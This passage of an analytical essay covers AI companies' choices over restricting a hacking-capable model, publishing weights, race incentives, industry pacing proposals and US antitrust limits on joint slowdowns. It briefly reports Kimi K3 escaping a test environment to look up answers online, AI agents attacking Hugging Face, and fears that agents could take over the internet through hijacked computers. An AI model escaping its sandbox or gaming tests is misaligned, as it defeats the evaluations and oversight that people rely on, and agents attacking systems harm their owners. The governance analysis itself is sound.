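A restriction gives defenders time, which they need because, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If defenders knew of 10,000 flaws and fixed 1,000 a month, attackers could still use 8,000 after two months and 4,000 after six.

A careless rival can undo much of the benefit of restricting a model, as it can with the precautions in a safety framework. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards two months after a company restricts its own, keeping the restrictions for another four months loses the company sales but protects very few people. The extra four months still do some good if the rival restricts its model too.

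Filtering reduces the revenue a company loses by being cautious, because it can sell to ordinary customers and still withhold most of the dangerous help. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addresses cynics who ask why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and looks to economics for an answer. Pressure from rivals is probably part of the reason, since Anthropic admitted to accepting cruder filters to launch sooner. But in the month before the launch, the company also moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards.

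By December, Anthropic's restriction had lasted eight months, although the model it first covered, Mythos Preview, was out of date. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, though the company may have changed the test tasks in between. Security teams now also have to apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic can keep extending the restriction because its models are closed, unlike Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

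### What Anthropic gained and lost

Through Glasswing, Anthropic signed up around 200 organisations, many of them large companies or operators of critical infrastructure. A company that has built its security checks around Claude has a reason to stay a customer, so the programme may bring in revenue for years.

The political results were mixed. Anthropic says it worked closely with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in the ten weeks before June 30, while the Pentagon was trying to keep the company's products out of defence work. But this didn't prevent the order of June 12, and some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei's warnings for the government's closer scrutiny of AI. Fable 5 was on sale for three days and then unavailable for nearly three weeks. OpenAI had shown officials its model beforehand. It had to wait 13 days for a full release but never had to withdraw the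 model from paying customers.

Anthropic also gave up lead time. Amodei wrote in October, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic and had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but the dates support his claim. About four months passed between February and the release of Fable 5, and for the first two the company hadn't announced the model. Amodei added that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point for their own products.

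The financial cost is harder to estimate. If a public release would have raised Anthropic's annualised revenue, $47 billion in May, by a tenth, the 63 days between the Mythos announcement and the Fable launch cost the company about $810 million, minus whatever the Glasswing partners paid. The 19 days offline in June cost roughly another $245 million. If Anthropic was short of computing power, caution cost it less than these figures suggest, because every chip running Mythos would have had to stop serving another paying customer.

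## Why companies publish or withhold model weights

Anthropic could restrict Mythos, and later switch it off, because it had not published the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control for good, along with the income from being the model's only seller. Several companies publish weights anyway, mostly because they expect to earn more from another part of their business.

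### What a company gains by giving a model away

A company may publish its model weights to push down the price of what its rivals sell. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg claimed that developers could run Meta's largest Llama model on their own machines for about half the cost of using a closed model such as GPT-4o, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024). Meta loses little when the price of AI falls, because it earns its money from advertising. OpenAI has to match the lower price or lose customers. TIME wrote that the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure. Azoulay and colleagues thought that a "rogue" technology giant of this kind, which uses openness against other large companies, might be the best hope for open-source AI.

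Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor. He complained that Apple taxed developers and blocked features that Meta wanted to offer on Apple's devices. If enough outsiders build on a free model, it becomes a standard that no rival controls, and Meta can also use the tools and improvements those outsiders make. Zuckerberg's 2024 essay described Llama as a step towards open-source AI "becoming the industry standard", according to Fortune (2025).

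A company that is behind can use free weights to win developers who would otherwise buy from the leader. The coding start-up Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work, according to Fortune (2026). American companies may be reluctant to send their code to a Chinese provider, but they can run an open-weight model on servers they trust.

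Free models also increase demand for computing power. Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its own Nemotron models, sells the chips, while Amazon and Alibaba rent them out.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still use the licence to keep some of the income from it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but large companies that want to host the model for others have to negotiate separate terms, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept almost nobody except Meta's biggest rivals from using the model.

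### What it gives up

Suppose again that a new model earns an extra *m* a month until an equally good free model appears *L* months later. If the company publishes its own weights on the first day, it loses most of that extra income, because anyone can now offer the same model. Let *G* be what publishing brings in elsewhere, such as cloud rentals. Publishing pays if

*G* > *m* × *L*

If *m* is $1 billion and *G* is $500 million, publishing pays only when the lead is shorter than about two weeks. A company with no lead loses nothing by publishing, so even a small *G* makes it worthwhile. This reasoning underlies the idea that followers publish their weights and leaders withhold them.

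Training costs don't appear in the formula because the company has already spent the money by the time it decides whether to publish. They matter earlier, because a company that expects to give its next model away has to pay for the training out of *G*, which gets harder as models become more expensive.

Companies also withhold weights because of the risk of misuse, since they can't withdraw published weights if criminals find a new use for the model. Altman gave this reason in July 2025 when he postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

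### Whether followers open and leaders close

The table compares eight releases with the pattern. Some of the positions rest on the developers' own claims.

| Date | Model | Weights | Developer's position | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Open | Slightly behind | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Open | Among the leaders | Partly |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Closed | Behind | No |
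| October 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder | Closed | Claims to lead on some tasks | Yes |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Behind | Yes |
| November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Close behind | Yes |
| November 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Closed | Claims to rival the leaders | Yes |
| December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | Open | Behind | Yes |

Meta has changed course several times. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that AI would remain so competitive that "open sourcing any given model isn't giving away a massive advantage". In July 2025, he became more cautious, citing the risks of superintelligence. He still promised to share some of Meta's work openly, but Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* suggested that he was preparing for a less open future.

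Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). On August 10, Meta moved back towards openness by publishing Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and promising the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

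Zuckerberg explained the August decision in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off.

Commercial motives may also explain the release. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from those two companies. Patience considered the release a way to reach people on hardware that Meta doesn't control, since Glimmer can run on a personal computer. Meta released Glimmer's weights while still withholding those of Muse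 Spark, the larger model from which it had distilled Glimmer.

As of September 2, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided about the newer 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On October 12, it launched its strongest models yet, which it offers through an API and a coding subscription (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). TMTPost reported in *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* that the most powerful version costs up to $200 a month, and concluded that Meta no longer prioritizes open-source models.

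Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights while it was behind its competitors, so its rank can't explain the decision. A change in how Meta hopes to make money may explain it better. According to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, subscriptions to the Muse agent could help pay for Meta's huge AI investments. Publishing the model's weights would put that income at risk.

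OpenAI is the opposite exception, a leader that published weights. On August 5, 2025, it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had said that January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its best model, and kept it closed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested both. gpt-oss scored nearly as high as GPT-5 on a general knowledge test (85.5% versus 89.8%) but much lower on a test of fixing real software bugs (42.6% versus 63.0%), which is work that businesses pay well for.

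The gpt-oss release attracted developers. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, and 10% as many as R1. By these figures, developers downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1. Downloads don't measure use, though. The smaller gpt-oss model can also run on a good laptop, while K2 Thinking needs a server.

Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing the weights and claimed that it performed about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This seems to fit the pattern, but Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, so it may just prefer to sell its largest models through its own cloud.

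The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. In February 2024, Mistral had sold the first Mistral Large without publishing its weights, even though GPT-4 was better.

Moonshot AI came closest to giving away a leading model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot sold access to the model for 12 days before it published the weights on November 4. Publishing may lose Moonshot fewer sales than it would lose Anthropic, because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. A company without enough chips to serve all its potential customers gives up fewer sales when others host its model.

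Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If that means a tenth of the cost per attempt, each task Ergo passes costs about 13% as much as each task Claude passes. Amazon earns money from its cloud whether customers choose Ergo or Claude, so giving a model away is less risky for Amazon.

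The pattern predicts fairly well what companies do with their strongest models, but the exceptions suggest a better rule. Companies tend to publish models they couldn't sell at a high price, and whether they could depends on their other business as well as their rank.

### What published weights do for safety

Outsiders can study an open-weight model much more freely than a closed one. Two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model as Moonshot serves it, behind a filter, with the published weights running on another company's machines without that filter. Agarwal turned the model's reasoning on for the filtered version and off for the unfiltered one, so differences between them may not be due to the filter. Researchers normally can't make this kind of comparison with Claude or ChatGPT, because the developer decides which version they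 can use. Researchers with the weights can also look inside the model and repeat one another's experiments years later on exactly the same version.

Open weights give criminals the same freedom as other users. Forkast points out that users can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run copies on machines disconnected from the internet, where nobody can monitor them. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal couldn't run K3 on a laptop but could run it on a rented server.

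Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. The institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A closed developer's restrictions therefore protect people for less time before open models catch up.

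Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models are safer, because governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals and can use the same models to keep them in check. The argument is reasonable for some kinds of hacking, since a bank can run thousands of copies of a model to look for flaws in its own systems. But the bank also has to repair the flaws, and an attacker needs only one that it hasn't repaired. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where extra computing power does little to protect people who have already been infected.

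The developer of an open-weight model has to do its most important safety work before release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI imitated what a skilled attacker might do by training a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even this version stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. Meta has promised that its independent board will approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

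### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The company said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so the cost of this decision is unusually easy to measure. These are the scores on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

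| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. A security company that wants an open-weight model to test its clients' defences now has a reason to choose DeepSeek. This is a commercial sacrifice, though probably a small one, since the model still does very well on ordinary coding.

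The safety benefit is also limited. The released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3, so a criminal who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro gets a much better hacking tool. Moonshot avoided setting a new record for open-weight models on this test only because DeepSeek had already set a higher one. One careless release could raise a limit based on the existing record for everyone, as with the clauses about rivals in safety frameworks.

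Leaving material out of a model's training data should be harder for users to undo than training the model to refuse. Users can train a model to stop refusing with a fairly small number of examples, but they have to supply any knowledge it lacks. However, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving material out of the later training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

Moonshot can't reserve the published model's hacking skills for vetted defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos, so its cuts affect defenders and attackers alike.

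Moonshot may have had other motives. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, K3 had drawn scrutiny when it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. Moonshot therefore had good reason to look responsible, but it still chose a measure that lowered its model's score and published the size of the loss.

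### How publishing everything could end the race

Moonshot's decision is about misuse, but publication could also affect the race between labs. In Gan's model, it can remove the race. If every lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making models more capable, all the labs work from one shared frontier and finish on the same day. No lab can then improve its chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership by going faster.

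Sharing also changes how a lab weighs danger against speed. Suppose one of three labs is considering extra research that would let it finish three months sooner. If it shares the findings, the effect is spread over all three labs, and each finishes about one month sooner. Sharing therefore removes about two thirds of the lab's gain in speed, while the research adds just as much danger for the lab.

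As a result, the labs slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In Gan's baseline scenario, this slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start. By Gan's formula, being four months ahead of two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 40%.
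- **Private research.** Labs still have a reason to race on anything they keep to themselves.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach labs in other countries, which the model leaves out.

A company can publish a model's weights without publishing all the research behind it. Anyone can run and adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the weights don't come with the training data or a full account of the methods, so a rival can't easily work out how to build the next version.

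Two further assumptions in the model favour openness. Gan reads the danger as loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out criminals' use of published findings. Gan also leaves out the expense of research, counting only its effect on timing and danger. In reality, a lab that published everything at once would struggle to recover its training costs. That might slow the race too, but by making research unprofitable rather than making labs more careful.

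### Pressure from free rivals

Some companies publish their weights while the leaders withhold theirs, which may make the leaders hurry. In the earlier example, a model costs $3 billion and earns an extra $1 billion a month while it leads, so a four-month lead leaves a profit of $1 billion. Spending one more month on testing would eliminate that profit if the free model still arrived on the same date. With a twelve-month lead, the same delay would cost only a ninth of the profit.

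The best evidence that competition hurries releases is a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It isn't clear which release dates moved. OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but Altman had already announced that it was about two weeks away.

Kimi K3 caused similar concern in July 2026. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) quotes an observer who said American labs were "clearly worried", since their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. But a company that lobbies against a rival or cuts its prices isn't necessarily testing its models less. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, soon after Moonshot published K3's weights.

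Free rival models can also make a race less attractive by shrinking the prize for leading. If they reduced that prize in Gan's baseline scenario from three times the value of the rest of the lab to the same value, the incentive to race would weaken as much as if the advantage of each month's head start were halved. In that case, which Gan calculated, racing labs would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

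So open-weight rivals can push a closed company to move faster or slower. They make it costlier to delay a model the company has already paid for, but they also reduce the reward for spending billions to lead with the next one. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leading companies expect to gain from staying ahead. A company that hopes to profit from a few months' lead over Kimi may give up if the lead becomes too short. One that expects AI to speed up its own research may think that a free model some months behind will never catch up, and so would have little reason to slow down.

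## Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

A company that expects the next lead to be decisive has little reason to slow down alone, but it may be willing to if its rivals do too. Several AI companies said in 2026 that they wanted an arrangement like this. American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, and it may forbid such an agreement even if the companies are sincerely trying to prevent a disaster.

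### Why companies want to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to control it. They wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

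Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). It thought that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. Felstead, a legal researcher, notes that a 2023 open letter asked every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

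### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. He had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before AI models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

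| Step | What it would involve | Who committed to it in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

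Anthropic's own commitment is to let people inspect its work, so the company could keep it without slowing down at all.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would be an effective check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. If Anthropic's evaluators earn much less than the engineers they check, they will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from investors in the company. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. Amodei does ask governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment, and a legal requirement would answer part of Karpf's objection.

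The second step is also limited by the size of the American lead over China. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The lead may be only a few months, judging by how closely Chinese open-weight models follow the best closed ones. Unless it is much longer than that, American companies can't slow down by a year or two and stay ahead without China's cooperation, which is the hardest of the three steps.

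### How rivals replied

Leaders of three of Anthropic's main rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the three gave a date or a maximum speed in his reply.

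Altman went a little further inside OpenAI and told employees that the company was considering slowing development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Karpf sees the plans for that sale as a sign that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first.

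Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected an industry-wide slowdown in their statements of September 15, preferring to leave safety to each company.

David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to control. But a company that slows down on its own may fall behind its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down without the government's help may face an antitrust suit.

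OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared this to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss the pace of development. Both could be right, because sharing safety lessons carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit progress.

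### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). Each company promised four layers of control and audit:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
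3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It contains no penalties, doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, and doesn't require them to publish the audits. It leaves open whether the government should later turn the steps into law.

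Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg and Huang probably found the accord easy to accept because each company still sets its own pace.

In Gan's model of the race, the accord doesn't slow any lab down, because each lab still gains just as much by finishing sooner. The audits can reduce the risk only by getting labs to do more or better safety work, and the labs respond by speeding up. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

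In this model, a limit on speed reduces the risk of catastrophe more when it binds every lab. If all three labs kept capability research to 10% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would be 52%, compared with 68% if only one did.

Gan doesn't model the auditing itself, so these figures can't show how well the accord's audits will work. Gan also leaves out a possible benefit of the audits. Auditors already familiar with several companies could quickly report a breach of a joint slowdown, which would make the slowdown easier to keep, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies would first have to agree on a limit.

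### Four kinds of cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate it, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices or restrict output are usually illegal per se.

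Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four antitrust concerns about cooperation on safety. They are output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation (in which rivals divide up customers or products) and the exchange of competitively sensitive information. Here is how they might apply to some invented cases:

| Cooperation | Probably lawful | Much riskier | Main concern in the riskier case |
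|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | OpenAI warns Google about a new way around safety filters | OpenAI also tells Google its release dates and planned prices | Exchange of sensitive information |
| Common tests | Companies use the same test for help with biological weapons | They agree to add the same "safety fee" to every subscription | Price fixing |
| Joint research | Two companies pay for a study of how to monitor agents | They agree that one will sell coding agents and the other medical ones | Market allocation |
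| Agreed delay | Each company decides for itself whether to pause after a public warning | All of them promise to hold back their next models for six months | Output restriction |

Companies already do some of the things in the second column. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards projects. Under that rule, companies can explain a project's benefits, but they may still lose.

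A common test carries more antitrust risk when companies have to act on the result. Rivals that only publish their scores can each still sell what they like, but an agreement not to sell any model that fails restricts output. The White House accord avoids this restriction because the companies promised controls rather than delays, but Gan notes that their regular meetings to set standards may still raise antitrust concerns.

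### Why an agreed delay is the hardest case

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to the scheme.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the legal risk is low, but there is little to stop one of them from continuing. A formal agreement between developers carries the most legal risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

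To make a pause effective, companies that don't trust one another need written promises, inspections and a penalty for cheating. These features also make the pause legally dangerous, because they would all help to prove in court that there was an agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a justification. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results.

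AI companies could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to this argument. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei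 and the employees' statement from July.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private, self-serving agreements. Both sides say they are worried about catastrophe, but they disagree about whether competition makes it more likely.

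The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Executives can praise the same essay in public without promising each other anything, and "Dario is right" doesn't specify how much to slow down. Lehane's remark that three of the companies had been talking for weeks could be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which could be difficult in OpenAI's case because it launched GPT-6.2 later that autumn.

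### Who loses from a cartel, and who loses from a race

Whatever happens to this lawsuit, subscribers have good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown, because it could be very profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. If all the leading companies agreed to develop new models more slowly, they could cut their enormous research spending and keep charging for the old models.

An antitrust exemption for talks about safety could also help companies agree to do less safety work. In Tsoy's model, competing firms would earn more if they all agreed to skimp on safety.

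But a race can also harm people who aren't subscribers, and a subscriber's claim doesn't cover their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals agree to delay their releases by six months for extra testing. The delay deprives 50 million subscribers of improvements worth $5 a month to each, a total loss of $1.5 billion. If the testing lowers the chance of a $300 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%, it saves outsiders $1.8 billion on average. The delay is worthwhile overall, but a court that considered only the subscribers would forbid it.

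If the testing lowered the chance only to 0.8%, outsiders would gain $600 million, and the delay would do more harm than good. The companies would save the same amount on research either way, so no one could tell from their support for the delay which case was true. Someone without a stake in the savings would have to judge how much the delay would improve safety.

Customers might also lose less than the example suggests. As Gan points out, a limit on capability research frees computing power to serve customers. They might get cheaper or faster answers from existing models while they wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model has no prices, so it can't be used to determine whether customers would be better off overall.

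An agreement would be easier to defend under antitrust law if it dealt only with safety risks. Gan distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, although a court might well see a research limit as a restriction on future output. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. These conditions would also make it harder for companies to use a pause as cover for a cartel, as long as whoever decides doesn't work for them.

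### Exemptions, guidance and law

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf would rather regulators use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about AI systems that escape human control, threats from cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September, lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. The exemption would cover a warning about a dangerous capability, but apparently not an agreement to delay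 a model. It could also help the companies stop rivals from copying their models, which gives them a commercial reason to support it.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators.

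Companies have less guidance than they used to. From 2000 until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically.

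Clearer guidelines would help companies that mainly fear the federal government, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. A waiver from a federal agency would probably have the same weakness. Congress could give companies much stronger protection by requiring developers to pause work whenever a model crossed a danger threshold. A company that paused would then be obeying the law, and nobody could reasonably accuse it of conspiring with its rivals.

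## Regulation as a common floor or a barrier to entry

A law that made every developer pause at a danger threshold would largely solve the antitrust problem. The leading AI companies want a say in how such a law is written, so they endorse bills, hire lobbyists and publish their own proposals. Their critics suspect them of asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Two explanations for the same request

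Ethan Bueno de Mesquita co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research, he argues that companies may support regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In the earlier example, two companies each earned 4 if both were strict about safety and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cut corners, it earned 5 and its rival earned 1. Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that cuts corners. Cutting corners alone then earns only 3, and cutting corners alongside the rival earns nothing. Each company now does better by being strict whatever the other does, so both earn 4 instead of 2, which gives them a good reason to lobby for the fine.

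The less flattering explanation is that a leading company might accept the fixed costs of regulation because the same costs could drive out smaller competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers, audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that sells $20 million a year.

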